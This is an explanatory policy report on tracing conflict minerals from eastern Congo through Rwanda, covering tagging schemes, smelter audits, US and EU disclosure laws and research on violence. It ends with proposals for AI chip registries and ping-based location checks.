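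Prices provide some independent evidence that traders in Rwanda had been relying on ore from Rubaya. On 28 January 2026 a collapse at the mine killed more than 200 people and interrupted production. Argus (2026) reported that tantalum ore prices in Rwanda spiked as the flow from Rubaya paused. A shortage at such a large mine would raise prices elsewhere too, but reliance on its ore would explain the immediate jump in Rwanda.

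### Seven exporters and a rival scheme

Seven companies handled almost 85% of Rwanda's coltan exports between January 2023 and September 2025, according to customs data seen by Global Witness. With so few exporters, officials could check every large shipment before it left the country.

Global Witness found direct evidence that at least five of the seven had bought coltan from Rubaya: African Panther Resources, Boss Mining Solution, Kanzamin, Philbert Trading Minerals and Sunrise Metal Company. Most of the evidence comes from traders who said they had sold to these companies. A Kanzamin employee confirmed that the company bought from Rubaya and said it had a small laboratory there to test the ore. When a researcher posed as a Rubaya trader, Sunrise offered to buy the coltan and help get it across the border.

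Several of the companies' customers disputed these findings. Halcyon, a trading company in the United Arab Emirates, confirmed buying from Kanzamin but denied that the coltan came from Rubaya, and said Global Witness had no evidence about particular transactions. Traxys, a Luxembourg trading company that bought almost all of African Panther's coltan until March 2025, said it had traced its purchases to specific Rwandan mines. If the exporters had false tags, though, customers who checked the paperwork carefully could still have traced the coltan to the wrong mine.

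ITSCI recorded 70 incidents involving implausible production or misuse of tags in 2025, and it has suspended six exporters since the crisis began. But it lifted African Panther's suspension after three months, and a trader said the company had continued to buy from Rubaya after the suspension. ITSCI never suspended Kanzamin, despite a level 1 incident in which a supplier's depot contained an implausible amount of ore.

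Some exporters could also turn to another tracing scheme. Better Mining, run by the consultancy SLR, expanded in Rwanda in 2025 and worked with several companies that ITSCI had suspended or was about to suspend.

| Exporter | ITSCI | Better Mining |
|---|---|---|
| Space Mining | Suspended October 2025 | Joined March 2025 |
| Philbert Trading Minerals | Suspended November 2025 | Joined November 2025 |
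| Sunrise Metal Company | Suspended April 2025 | Application under way in early 2026; no tags issued |

Sunrise stopped exporting after its suspension. At exactly the same time, a new company called Better Off Equipment & Solutions began selling coltan to three of Sunrise's former customers. The new company's corporate documents mention Sunrise's address, and it started working with Better Mining that month. Global Witness infers that Better Off had taken over Sunrise's coltan business. Neither company replied to questions.

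According to traders, Space Mining and Philbert bought coltan from Rubaya while working with Better Mining. Better Mining denied tagging any ore linked to the conflict and said Global Witness had not shown that such ore entered its system. It cited its field monitoring, control over tags and outside audits. But it does not publish its members' names or the risks it finds, so buyers get less information from it than from ITSCI.

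Competition between tagging schemes could improve tracing if buyers rewarded the stricter scheme. But it weakens enforcement if an exporter that loses one scheme's tags can quickly get another's, because a scheme that acts alone then risks losing members and income. Sharing lists of suspended companies, owners and addresses would make such switching harder, as would a single limit on each mine's tags across all schemes.

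### Chemical fingerprints

The composition of ore gives some evidence of its origin, even after a smuggler has removed the tag. German government scientists developed a method called the analytical fingerprint, in which a laboratory samples a shipment, identifies its minerals and measures the trace elements in individual grains. The laboratory then compares the results with reference samples from the mine named in the shipment's papers. A poor match suggests that the papers are false, even if the laboratory cannot tell where the ore came from.

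Mixing ore from different mines makes the test harder. Suppose an exporter blends one tonne of coltan from Rubaya with three tonnes from a Rwandan mine. Most of the grains will match the Rwandan reference samples, so the laboratory has to analyse enough grains to find the ones from Rubaya. It also needs good reference samples from hundreds of small mines, some of which lie in similar rock on both sides of the border.

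These difficulties only partly explain why the method is little used. An expert involved in the matter told Global Witness that Rwanda has repeatedly refused to apply it, so nobody has ever used the German system for its intended purpose. Rwanda questions the method's reliability. Global Witness says experts broadly accept it as highly effective, although some of the research Global Witness cites comes from scientists who worked on the method. A blind trial with samples of known origin from both countries could settle much of this disagreement.

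Rwanda also has a financial reason to be reluctant. Coltan has been its second-largest export earner, after gold, since 2023, and the government charges a 5% tax on exports. *Violence for Sale* (Behalal, 2026) describes coltan as Rwanda's "de facto reward" in the M23 conflict.

Some companies say they already use similar tests. Halcyon and SOGECOM, a Congolese exporter that sold to Halcyon, cited "geo-fingerprinting" as evidence that they had not bought from Rubaya's main concessions. Traxys said the minerals in its Rwandan coltan differed from those found in the DRC. A company that chooses its own samples can pick clean ones, so these results would be stronger evidence if an independent inspector had taken samples at random from the shipments.

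A cheaper warning sign is the ore's grade, or tantalum content, which exporters usually have measured anyway because it affects the price. Global Witness saw a test result of over 41% for one sample from Rwanda, where coltan typically has a much lower grade. Alex Stewart International, the laboratory company, said it could not comment. A high grade would justify a closer look, but a trader could hide it by blending in lower-grade ore. One tonne at 41% mixed with two tonnes at 25% averages about 30%.

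### The regional certificate

Governments in the region also have their own certificate, modelled on the Kimberley Process. The International Conference on the Great Lakes Region, a body of twelve African states including the DRC and Rwanda, approved the system in 2010. It covers gold as well as the 3T ores. Member governments are supposed to inspect mines, record who handles the ore and issue a certificate for each export. The certificate depends partly on the tags, so if a smuggler obtains Rwandan tags for Congolese ore, Rwanda can issue a genuine certificate with the wrong origin.

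The system also lacks the Kimberley Process's strongest feature, a duty on the main importing countries to turn away uncertified goods. China, which processes most of Rwanda's coltan, is not a member of the regional body. Members also can't easily make another member's government investigate its own exports. The DRC sent the body's secretariat official reports about the ore that M23 looted, but Rwanda opposed an inquiry into smuggling across the border, according to Global Witness. In July 2026 the DRC's president, Félix Tshisekedi, used his country's presidency of the UN Security Council to press for an international legal framework against the conflict minerals trade (Africa Confidential's *From UN pulpit, Tshisekedi calls for crackdown on conflict minerals trade*).

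## Smelter audits and company reports on conflict minerals

A 2010 US law and a 2017 EU law require companies to check whether their tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold finance armed groups. Companies have to question their suppliers, but they do not need a government certificate for the metal. Most rely on audits of the smelters and refiners that turn ore into metal.

### Smelters as the control point

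A phone maker may buy a circuit board from one company, which buys capacitors from another, which buys tantalum powder from a smelter. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), the last in a series of audits that Congress ordered, reports that a company may have about 1,000 suppliers across many tiers. A Congolese official estimated that the DRC alone has 4,000 to 5,000 mines producing the four metals. Far fewer companies smelt the ore, so checks on smelters, which GAO calls a "choke point", can cover most of the trade.

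A smelter is the last place where anyone can connect the metal to a mine, because it processes ore from many sources together. Under the OECD's guidance, smelters therefore collect detailed information about the mines and traders that supply them, while companies further down the supply chain find out which smelters their metal came from.

There are fewer smelters than mines or manufacturers, but still many. *Supply Chain Due Diligence*, a note from the EU Tax Observatory (Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin, 2025), counts 1,041 smelters and refiners of tin, tantalum and tungsten that companies named in their first years of reporting under the American law. About 180 were publicly known before. There are far fewer smelters to check for a single metal from a single country. Global Witness identified eight smelters that processed most of Rwanda's coltan between 2023 and September 2025, six of them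 in China, one in Kazakhstan and one in Thailand.

The leading audit programme is the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process (RMAP), run by an industry body, the Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI). Independent auditors compare a smelter's management and buying practices with the programme's standard, and RMI publishes a list of the smelters that conform. A smelter that buys from high-risk areas has to assess whether the mines could have produced the amounts it bought. Auditors review that assessment and the trading links between the mine and the smelter. They are mainly judging the smelter's own checks, and they do so after the ore has shipped. RMI says some ore shipped in 2024 or 2025 may not be reviewed until 2026.

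Smelters take part in audits because their customers want them to. GAO heard that some have withdrawn because many of their direct customers are not covered by the American conflict-minerals rule. Other customers still insist on audits, and one company told the government that it had removed every non-conforming smelter and refiner from its supply chain.

A phone maker can also know that its smelter passed an audit without knowing where the ore came from. Smelters treat their sources as commercial secrets, so some audit programmes disclose only whether a smelter's sources are high-risk or low-risk. Others publish one combined list of countries for all the smelters they audit.

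### What the American and European laws require

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act applies to companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator. The SEC adopted detailed rules in August 2012, and companies first reported in 2014.

A company first decides whether it needs any of the four metals to make its products or to make them work. If so, it makes a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry", usually by surveying its suppliers. If it has reason to believe the metal may have come from the DRC or an adjoining country, and may not be scrap, it has to investigate the source and chain of custody and publish a conflict minerals report.

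The law does not ban any purchase, so a company can report that its tantalum may have come from a mine held by rebels and keep selling its products. Congress relied on publicity to change companies' behaviour, and the SEC's original rule required companies to say which products they had "not found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In April 2014 an appeals court ruled that this requirement violated companies' right to free speech.

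SEC staff then told companies that they did not have to label their products, and that they needed an independent audit only if they chose to call a product "DRC conflict free". A company could therefore avoid the cost of an audit by saying that it did not know whether its minerals were clean. GAO found that only seven of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023 submitted an audit. In these audits, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the company's procedures follow a recognised framework and whether the company did what it described, but not on whether the minerals financed armed groups.

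In April 2017 SEC staff said they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that left the due diligence section out of their conflict minerals reports. The statement does not bind the SEC's commissioners, but it was still in place in 2026, according to Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026*. Some people in the industry told GAO that companies take it to mean there will be no penalties. Others said they had seen no change, because companies feared losing customers if they stopped reporting. The number of filers fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, though mergers and companies leaving the stock market may explain some of the decline.

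EU Regulation 2017/821, in effect since January 2021, applies to importers of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold and their ores, so a company that imports finished phones has no duty under it. Importers must follow the OECD's five steps: set up a management system, identify risks, respond to them, have independent auditors check the smelters, and report every year. In 2025 the EU recognised the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process (RMAP), a private audit programme. Global Witness says that importers who rely on RMAP can now claim to have met their obligations, so compliance with a European law can depend on a private audit.

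### What companies found out

GAO examined a random sample of 100 reports from 2023. Almost all the companies had asked where their minerals came from. After this first inquiry, 47% thought the minerals might have come from the DRC or its neighbours, 33% could not tell, and 15% had concluded that they had not. Nearly all the companies then investigated further. Of those, 62% still could not determine whether their minerals came from the region, and none could rule it out.

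Companies have not clearly become better at confirming the source of their minerals since they began reporting. GAO (2016) estimated that 67% could not do so for 2015. The estimate was 44% in 2020 (GAO, *Conflict Minerals*, 2021) and 53% in 2022 (GAO, *Conflict Minerals* report on that year's filings). Each estimate can be off by up to ten percentage points, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

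Even fewer companies could determine whether their minerals had benefited armed groups, which was what Congress cared about. In 2015, about 97% of those that investigated could not. By 2023, 15% said they could, and all of them reported that their minerals had not benefited armed groups. Companies with a reassuring answer have more reason to publish it, so these companies are probably not typical.

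Much of the trouble comes from the supplier surveys. Among companies that used one, 42% did not get answers from every supplier, and 43% of all companies complained of incomplete or inaccurate answers. Some suppliers also answer for all their products, not just the ones the customer buys. A capacitor maker might use tantalum from 12 smelters, only two of which supply the metal for one phone's capacitors. If it names all 12 and one of them buys ore in Rwanda, the phone maker cannot tell whether its own tantalum came from there.

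These reports have still been useful to outsiders. Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Toyota and other companies listed smelters that Global Witness linked to coltan from Rubaya. This does not prove that their products contain that coltan, but without the lists nobody outside the companies could have made the connection. Apple and some others stopped naming their smelters in 2024, which will make such investigations harder.

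### How smelters passed audits with smuggled ore

All eight smelters that Global Witness identified passed RMAP assessments in 2024 and 2025. Seven of the assessments covered at least part of the period after M23 took the Rubaya mines. UN experts had already reported smuggling from the area to Rwanda, and ITSCI had stopped tagging there. Global Witness believes at least four of the smelters probably processed ore linked to the war.

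The auditors missed it partly because they examine each smelter separately. If a Rwandan mine produces 10 tonnes of coltan a month and exporters sell 8 tonnes under its name to each of three smelters, each auditor sees an amount the mine could have produced, although the total is 24 tonnes.

| Tonnes per month | Bought under the mine's name | Mine's output | Auditor's likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
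| Smelter A | 8 | 10 | Plausible |
| Smelter B | 8 | 10 | Plausible |
| Smelter C | 8 | 10 | Plausible |
| All three | 24 | 10 | No auditor makes this comparison |

At least 14 of the 24 tonnes must have come from somewhere else. Global Witness says smelters and their auditors usually do not know who else buys from a mine, or how much. RMI oversees the assessments of all the smelters, so it could in principle collect figures on how much each smelter buys from each mine and add them up. The smelters would have to agree to share these figures, which they now keep from competitors.

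Auditors also lack other good evidence of where the ore came from. Rwanda has refused to use the German chemical test for origin, and smugglers have obtained genuine tags for Congolese ore. Using smelters as a control point saves customers from repeating the same checks, but if a smelter accepts mislabelled ore and its auditor accepts the smelter's records, every customer that relies on the audit is misled. When Global Witness asked Samsung about the Chinese smelter Ningxia Orient Tantalum Industry, Samsung said it had no concerns and cited the smelter's RMI audit.

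The audits may also have misjudged the risk at the start. RMAP reports indicate that two of the Chinese smelters, Jiujiang Jinxin and Ximei Resources, do not buy from high-risk areas, but Global Witness has trade data showing that both received Rwandan coltan during the period assessed. A smelter classed as not buying from high-risk areas would not have to carry out the extra checks on mine output.

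RMI rejected as unfounded the claim that its audits cannot ensure that smelters are conflict-free. It said that ore often takes a long time to travel from a mine to a smelter, and that at least one shipment had spent more than 12 months in a warehouse. It would not identify that shipment, citing confidentiality. It also said that much of the evidence predated the recent escalation of the war. Delays could well explain why an audit missed one shipment, but they would explain the two low-risk classifications only if all the Rwandan coltan those smelters bought had arrived outside the periods assessed.

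Global Witness's case also has a gap. The group combined customs data with traders' accounts of what they sold to exporters, but did not follow a particular batch of ore from Rubaya to a furnace. Ningxia Orient, Jiujiang Jinxin and a third Chinese smelter, Jiujiang Tanbre, denied buying conflict minerals. So did Ulba, the smelter in Kazakhstan, which said it had stopped buying from the region in May 2024.

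RMI added that it had tried to make the scope and limits of its audits clear. An audit can correctly find that a smelter followed the required procedures even if the ore was smuggled. But many customers want to know about the ore itself, and they often read the audit result as a finding about it. In 2016 GAO recommended that the US Commerce Department assess the accuracy of independent conflict-mineral audits and set standards for them. The department had not done so by February 2023.

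### Compliance costs and diverted trade

The leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked President Trump in a June 2026 letter to end, revise or waive the reporting duty. Citing a 2015 newspaper article, they wrote that companies had spent an estimated $709 million and six million staff hours trying to comply. That averages about $537,000 and 4,500 hours for each of the 1,321 companies that filed in 2014.

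The figure is plausible for the early years. Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin cite an SEC estimate that each company would spend $429,000 to $657,000 to set up a system, then $34,000 to $101,000 a year. Moreau-Kastler separately estimates annual internal costs at €30,000 to €70,000, and finds no increase for companies that could show they were low-risk. Companies have therefore already spent most of the money. At the SEC's annual rates, repeal would save the companies that filed in 2023 a total of $35 million to $103 million a year.

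Central Africa may have borne the larger cost. Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin report that exports of the 3T metals from the DRC and its neighbours fell by 76% after the law, the same effect as a 25% tariff. Exports fell to most destinations, not just the United States. They suggest that smelters around the world wanted to keep American customers and found it easier to buy elsewhere than to prove that Central African ore was clean. In 2015, a Rwandan minister told Congress that the result was an "Africa-free" market rather than a "conflict-free" one. Prices at the region's mines fell by about 16%.

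Companies' choices may not explain the whole fall, because the DRC's president also banned mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011. Smuggling from the DRC into Rwanda cannot easily explain the fall, since the total includes Rwanda's exports.

Some of the trade shifted to routes through what Moreau-Kastler calls "legal havens", places where secretive company and financial laws hide who is trading and where authorities cooperate little with other countries. The share of the region's 3T exports that went to these havens rose by 15.7 percentage points. The havens concentrated their own exports on countries with many suppliers of American companies, so the ore could still end up in American products, with its origin harder to discover.

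How much ore took this route is less clear. Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin put the figure at about 24%, but describe it once as a share of the fall in exports and once as a share of the trade. If exports fell from 100 tonnes to 24, a quarter of the fall would be 19 tonnes, while a quarter of the remaining trade would be 6 tonnes.

Global Witness found that many exporters of Rwandan coltan sell to trading companies in places such as the United Arab Emirates and Hong Kong, which sell the ore on to smelters. The exporter and the trading company often have the same owners or directors, and people in the industry told Global Witness that the extra sale serves to obscure the supply chain.

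### Violence in eastern Congo after 2010

Congress hoped that armed groups would lose income from minerals and come under pressure to stop fighting. Several groups of economists have tested whether violence fell. Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim (2017) used data on where violence took place to study the period up to the end of 2012. GAO later applied their method to a longer period, July 2004 to December 2022.

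GAO used a version of the difference-in-differences comparison that researchers had used for the Kimberley Process. It compared the territories of the eastern DRC that the law was likely to affect most with the other territories, before and after July 2010. The first group was made up of territories in the three provinces under the president's mining ban and those with a mine on a US State Department map of conflict mining zones. For each territory and month, GAO looked at whether any battles, explosions or attacks on civilians had occurred, and how many. The data came from ACLED, an organisation that compiles reports of violence from the media and local observers. GAO also controlled for mineral prices, rainfall, earlier violence and nearby fighting.

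It found no sign that violence had fallen. In affected territories with gold mines, a violent event in any given month became 43% to 95% more likely than it had been on average before the law. For example, if a territory had previously seen violence in 20% of months, the share would rise to between 29% and 39%.

GAO summarises other studies that found more violence where there was gold, including those by Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt (2018), Jeffrey Bloem (2023), and Bok Baik and colleagues (2024).

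| Study | Around 3T mines | Around gold mines |
|---|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim | Battles may have moved away | Battles may have moved there |
| Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt | – | More battles, looting and attacks on civilians |
| Bloem | Battles may have moved away | Battles may have moved there |
| Baik and colleagues | Conflict less likely | Conflict more likely |
| GAO | No general reduction | Violence more likely |

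Gold is easier to carry and harder to trace than the other metals, and most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia that the American rule doesn't cover. Armed groups that lost money from tin or coltan could therefore try to replace it by fighting over gold.

Parker and Vadheim also found more looting and violence against civilians. They suggest that the law drove armed groups from mines, and that the groups looted to replace the lost income. Bloem found that the probability of conflict in the DRC roughly doubled through 2016. He also found 42% to 51% fewer workers at the 3T mines that IPIS visited between 2009 and 2017. He suggests that some miners who lost their livelihoods had more reason to join an armed group.

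Other evidence is more favourable to the law. In a 2017 cable, the State Department reported that reforms linked to tracing had reduced armed groups' presence and crime around 3T mines. A 2020 survey of households near mines found less interference by undisciplined soldiers and more visits by state mining officials where tracing schemes operated, but households there did not feel any safer.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Parker and Vadheim studied the mining ban and the first two years after the law, when buyers were leaving the region and tagging had just begun. Baik and colleagues studied what changed after companies started reporting in 2014, when tagging was more established. The household survey measured soldiers' behaviour near particular mines, so it could show an improvement there even if battles had increased elsewhere. Tracing may well have made some 3T mines safer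 while the law as a whole did not reduce violence.

It is harder to tell how much of the effect the law caused. The SEC objected that GAO had blamed the SEC's 2012 rule for the effects of the 2010 Act. GAO replied that companies and governments had started to react as soon as the Act passed. But the Congolese mining ban began only two months after the Act, and GAO used the area under the ban to help define which territories the law had affected. The comparison therefore cannot cleanly separate the effects of the American law from those of the ban.

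The SEC also criticised the data on violence, which depend on what journalists and local groups manage to report. GAO ran extra checks to account for this and for the surge in fighting after 2017, which experts attribute partly to new militias and shifting alliances. Its main results did not change. In a separate analysis of eight neighbouring countries, GAO found that violence had changed about as much as it had in other poor countries that the rule does not cover.

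GAO concluded that the rule alone had not been enough to improve peace and security in the DRC. Experts told GAO they would not have expected the rule to do so, because minerals help sustain the fighting but are not its main cause. Armed groups also tax households, crops and travellers. M23, for example, earned an average of $27,000 a month from people carrying goods through one crossing on the Ugandan border.

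### Company checks compared with state certificates

The committee leaders cite GAO and Parker and Vadheim in their letter, but leave out GAO's finding that the rule had encouraged companies to trace their minerals. In January 2026 a House committee voted 30 to 24 for a bill to repeal the reporting duty, according to FastDemocracy's *HR 7085* (2026). Meanwhile, IPIS and other critics of the Kimberley Process want the diamond trade to rely more on company due diligence.

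Companies can act faster than the Kimberley Process because they can drop a supplier without asking any government. Kimberley Process members argued over Zimbabwe for three years. Taniobis, the smelter in Thailand, says it stopped buying from the DRC and Rwanda at the end of 2023, and the trading company Traxys says it stopped buying tantalum from Rwanda in May 2025. But other buyers took the ore. China's imports of Rwandan coltan rose from 1,571 tonnes in 2023 to 2,286 in 2024, so the companies that left protected their own supply chains more than they reduced the trade.

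Due diligence can also cover harms that governments prefer to leave out of a treaty or certificate. One tracing scheme in the region told GAO it had recorded 1,613 alleged incidents in one year, 159 of them highly serious. The incidents included corruption, human rights abuses, and misconduct by armed groups and security forces. The Kimberley Process's definition of conflict diamonds leaves out violence by security forces.

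State certification is stronger than company reporting at the border, where customs officers must turn away uncertified diamonds, whereas an American manufacturer that cannot determine the origin of its tantalum only has to report that. Research on violence does not show which approach works better. The results for diamonds look more favourable, but the main diamond wars were ending anyway, and armed groups in the eastern DRC could turn to gold instead.

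Neither government certification nor company due diligence can establish a mineral's origin if the first record is false. In Rwanda, smelters and their auditors rely on much of the same paperwork as the government's export certificate. For due diligence to be more reliable than the certificate, buyers need evidence that neither the exporter nor the exporting government controls, such as independent tests of the ore or the total that all smelters bought from each mine.

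Without such evidence, a cautious company's main option is to avoid the whole country. Global Witness recommends that companies stop buying Rwandan coltan until M23 leaves the Rubaya mines, unless they have themselves checked the ore's origin and grade before export. This would probably keep out more smuggled ore than the audits have. It would also deprive honest Rwandan miners of buyers, much as companies' retreat from Central Africa after 2010 hurt miners who had nothing to do with armed groups.

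The EU's regulation could combine some strengths of both approaches, because it places a legal duty on importers and uses a standard that covers more than rebel finance. But for now, importers can rely on the same audit programme that passed all eight smelters of Rwandan coltan.

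## Chip registries and location checks: proposals to trace AI chips

Ore and rough diamonds have no serial numbers, so tracing schemes attach tags or papers to them. A chip can carry its own identifier, and only a few factories make the most advanced chips. Researchers have proposed two ways to use these facts for tracing. A chip registry is a database of individual AI chips that records their owners, transfers and places of use. Location verification is any method of checking where a chip is after its sale, and it can be used to test whether the registry's entries are true. In early December 2026 the United States required neither, but Congress was close to requiring some kind of check on chips sold abroad.

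### From the factory to the scrapyard

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes the basic registry. Chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a ledger, which auditors would use to detect diversion and decide who is liable for it.

In a hypothetical example, a factory in Taiwan finishes a chip in January and registers it under a unique identifier. In March a server maker buys the chip and installs it in a server with seven others. In May a data centre in Malaysia buys the server. Both companies report the sale, and the server maker stays responsible for the chips until the buyer confirms delivery. From then on, auditors can ask the data centre to show them the chip. When the chip fails, a recycler checks its identifier, destroys it and closes the record.

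The registry always lists one holder for each chip, and that holder has to produce the chip or explain its absence. With a registry, officials in the Operation Gatekeeper case could have asked the Texas buyer, within weeks of the first sale, where its chips were. But a shell company with no assets has little to fear from a fine, so liability works best if sellers also have to find out who their buyers are. Al Ramiah and colleagues include such "know your customer" checks in their plan, like those banks run for new accounts.

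The identifier has to be hard to copy. A printed serial number would not have exposed the replica servers in the Super Micro case, because anyone can print another label. How to add an identifier cheaply without damaging the chip is an open question, according to Sastry and colleagues. One idea they mention is a physically unclonable function, which uses tiny differences between chips as a fingerprint.

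The last entry is also open to abuse. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and 100 fail in a year. If it reports 300 failures and nobody inspects the scrap, it can sell 200 working chips that the registry lists as destroyed. Someone independent of the data centre therefore has to see the failed chips.

### Chips that never enter the registry

A factory could leave some of its chips off the registry. Sastry and colleagues call these "ghost chips", after "ghost guns", which have no serial number. They think a secret factory for chips near the state of the art would be very hard to build, and that an existing factory would be unlikely to under-report. Inspectors could check by putting instruments on the production line or looking for undeclared purchases of materials.

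Some of the chips on every silicon wafer are defective, so counting wafers would not show how many working chips a factory has made. If a factory processes 1,000 wafers with 60 chips on each, and 80% of the chips work, it has 48,000 to sell. If it tells the registry that only 70% work, it declares 42,000 and can sell the other 6,000 in secret. To check the declared figure, inspectors would need the test results for each wafer or the defective chips themselves.

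Chips sold before the registry starts are a larger problem. Millions are already in use, and the holders of smuggled ones have no reason to register them. A registry of new chips would become more complete as older chips wore out or became obsolete, but for several years it would cover only some of the chips in use.

As a smaller first step, CNAS has suggested that BIS use its existing powers to require a notification whenever a controlled AI chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. This would give officials a list of chips abroad without a new law or an international agreement. The list would be enough for export controls, but not for a treaty that limits every member's AI development, because it would leave out chips that stay in the United States.

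### Who would run a registry

Sastry and colleagues leave open who would run the ledger. Companies would have to report, and the "policymakers" who require it could be a single government or an international coalition. The paper wants governments to settle certain questions first, such as how a corrupt or oppressive official might misuse the data and whether small buyers could be exempt. It notes that tracking large transactions has precedents, such as the US requirement that businesses report cash payments above $10,000.

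*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) ties the registry to a treaty. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would certify each country's regulation of the most advanced AI. To be certified, a government would need to know about the large data centres and training runs on its territory. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", countries without certified regulation could not import advanced chips. Members would start with unique chip identifiers and a registry, then add custody records and random audits, and later build security features into the chips.

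Belfield thinks this is feasible because so few companies make the chips. The dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. Having so few manufacturers makes new chips easy to count at the source, but it doesn't help with finding them after several resales.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry that would record buyers as well as chips and components. They compare their system to taxation, in which a tax code sets the rules, employers withhold tax in advance and auditors look for evasion afterwards. The registry would mainly help the auditors, who could compare its records with what they find in a data centre.

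The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI smarter than humans, has proposed the most demanding design. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead through an executive council, with a technical body to coordinate inspections. Members would have to find the AI chips already on their territory, track all new ones and place them under monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit in two ordinary servers.

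Governments would find existing chips by combining company reports with sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers, intelligence and inspections of suspected sites. They would then monitor what the chips do, because the treaty would ban the largest training runs and require approval for medium-sized ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

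| Proposal | Who oversees it | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|
| Sastry and colleagues | Left open | Transfers, reported by producers, sellers and resellers |
| Belfield | An international agency that certifies each country's rules | The most advanced chips and their chain of custody |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | A global regime | Chips, key components and buyers |
| Scher and colleagues | A council led by the United States and China | Existing chips, new production and how owners use the chips |

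Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would each have to open their own data centres to checks that the other trusts. The other three proposals could begin with the chip-making countries, which could refuse to sell to anyone who did not report.

### How many chips inspectors need to check

Inspectors do not have to look at every chip. If a fraction *f* of the registered chips is missing and inspectors check *n* chips at random, then:

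chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose a country has 1 million registered chips and 20,000 of them (2%) are missing. If inspectors check 150 chips at random, the chance that all 150 are in place is 0.98^150, or about 5%. The inspectors therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 1,000 chips are missing, that chance falls to 14%.

| Chips missing out of 1 million | Share missing | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
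|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2% | About 150 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 100 | 0.01% | About 29,500 |
| 17 | 0.0017% | About 162,000 |

(The last two figures allow for the fact that inspectors would not check the same chip twice.)

Random checks can therefore detect large-scale smuggling cheaply, but they are not a way to enforce a limit as low as MIRI's. Someone who took 17 chips would exceed the limit of 16, but inspectors would have to check about a sixth of the country's chips to have a good chance of noticing.

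These figures hold only if the registry is complete. If 20,000 chips were never registered, inspectors could check every chip in the registry and find nothing missing.

They also assume that nobody can replace a missing chip with something else. If convincing fakes fill half the gaps, inspectors could notice only 1% of the chips missing instead of 2%, and the chance that 150 checks find at least one missing chip falls from 95% to 78%. An operator with enough warning could also borrow real chips from another site. Reading each chip's identifier electronically would expose both tricks, as long as nobody can copy the identifier.

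The sample must also be drawn at random from across the country, which is expensive if inspectors have to check the chips in person. Suppose the million chips are in 50 data centres of equal size, and smugglers have emptied one of them. A random sample of 150 chips would send inspectors to about 48 of the 50 sites. If they saved on travel by choosing three sites at random and checking 50 chips at each, their chance of visiting the empty one would be 6%. Checking chips over the internet avoids this problem, because testing a distant chip costs no more than testing a nearby one.

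### Timing a chip's reply

Ping-based location verification calculates the farthest a chip could be from a trusted server by timing the chip's signed replies. The server, called a landmark, is in a known place and sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key (a secret code stored inside it) and sends it back. The server times the reply and checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from a holder of that key. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

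No signal can travel faster than light, so the time sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × signal speed

Suppose a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds. The signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so the chip is probably within 1,000 kilometres. Even at the speed of light in empty space, 300 kilometres per millisecond, it could be at most 1,500 kilometres away. The chip cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

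A slow reply narrows down a chip's location much less. If a chip in Malaysia is on a congested network and takes 40 milliseconds to answer, its maximum possible distance from the landmark rises to 4,000 kilometres at fibre speed, a range that includes much of China. The owner has failed to prove where the chip is, but may have done nothing wrong. Officials could repeat the test when the network is less busy, use a closer landmark or send an inspector.

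Location checks are also harder near a border. A landmark in Hanoi is about 150 kilometres from China, so a reply would have to arrive within 1.5 milliseconds to rule out a location across the border. That leaves the chip very little time to sign the number. For chips near a border, officials would need several landmarks on different sides or another kind of evidence.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares ping-based location checks with satellite positioning. GPS is much more precise but easier to fake. A smuggler can delay a ping, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot make the signal arrive sooner than physics allows. The paper estimates that setting up the landmarks and maintaining them for several years would cost under $1 million.

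IAPS recommends combining location checks with a central registry. A ping can confirm that a chip is near Singapore, but officials also need to know which chips should be there and whom to ask if one stops responding.

BIS would benefit most from the reduced need for travel. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as "extremely constrained". If automated checks cleared most chips, BIS officers could visit the sites where chips had stopped responding.

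### Copied keys and hardware fingerprints

A signed reply shows where the chip's key is, but the chip itself may be elsewhere. If someone with physical access to the chip managed to extract its key, they could put the key on an ordinary computer near the landmark. That computer would answer on time while the chip worked in another country. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider this the main security problem with remote location checks and say chips probably need better protection against tampering.

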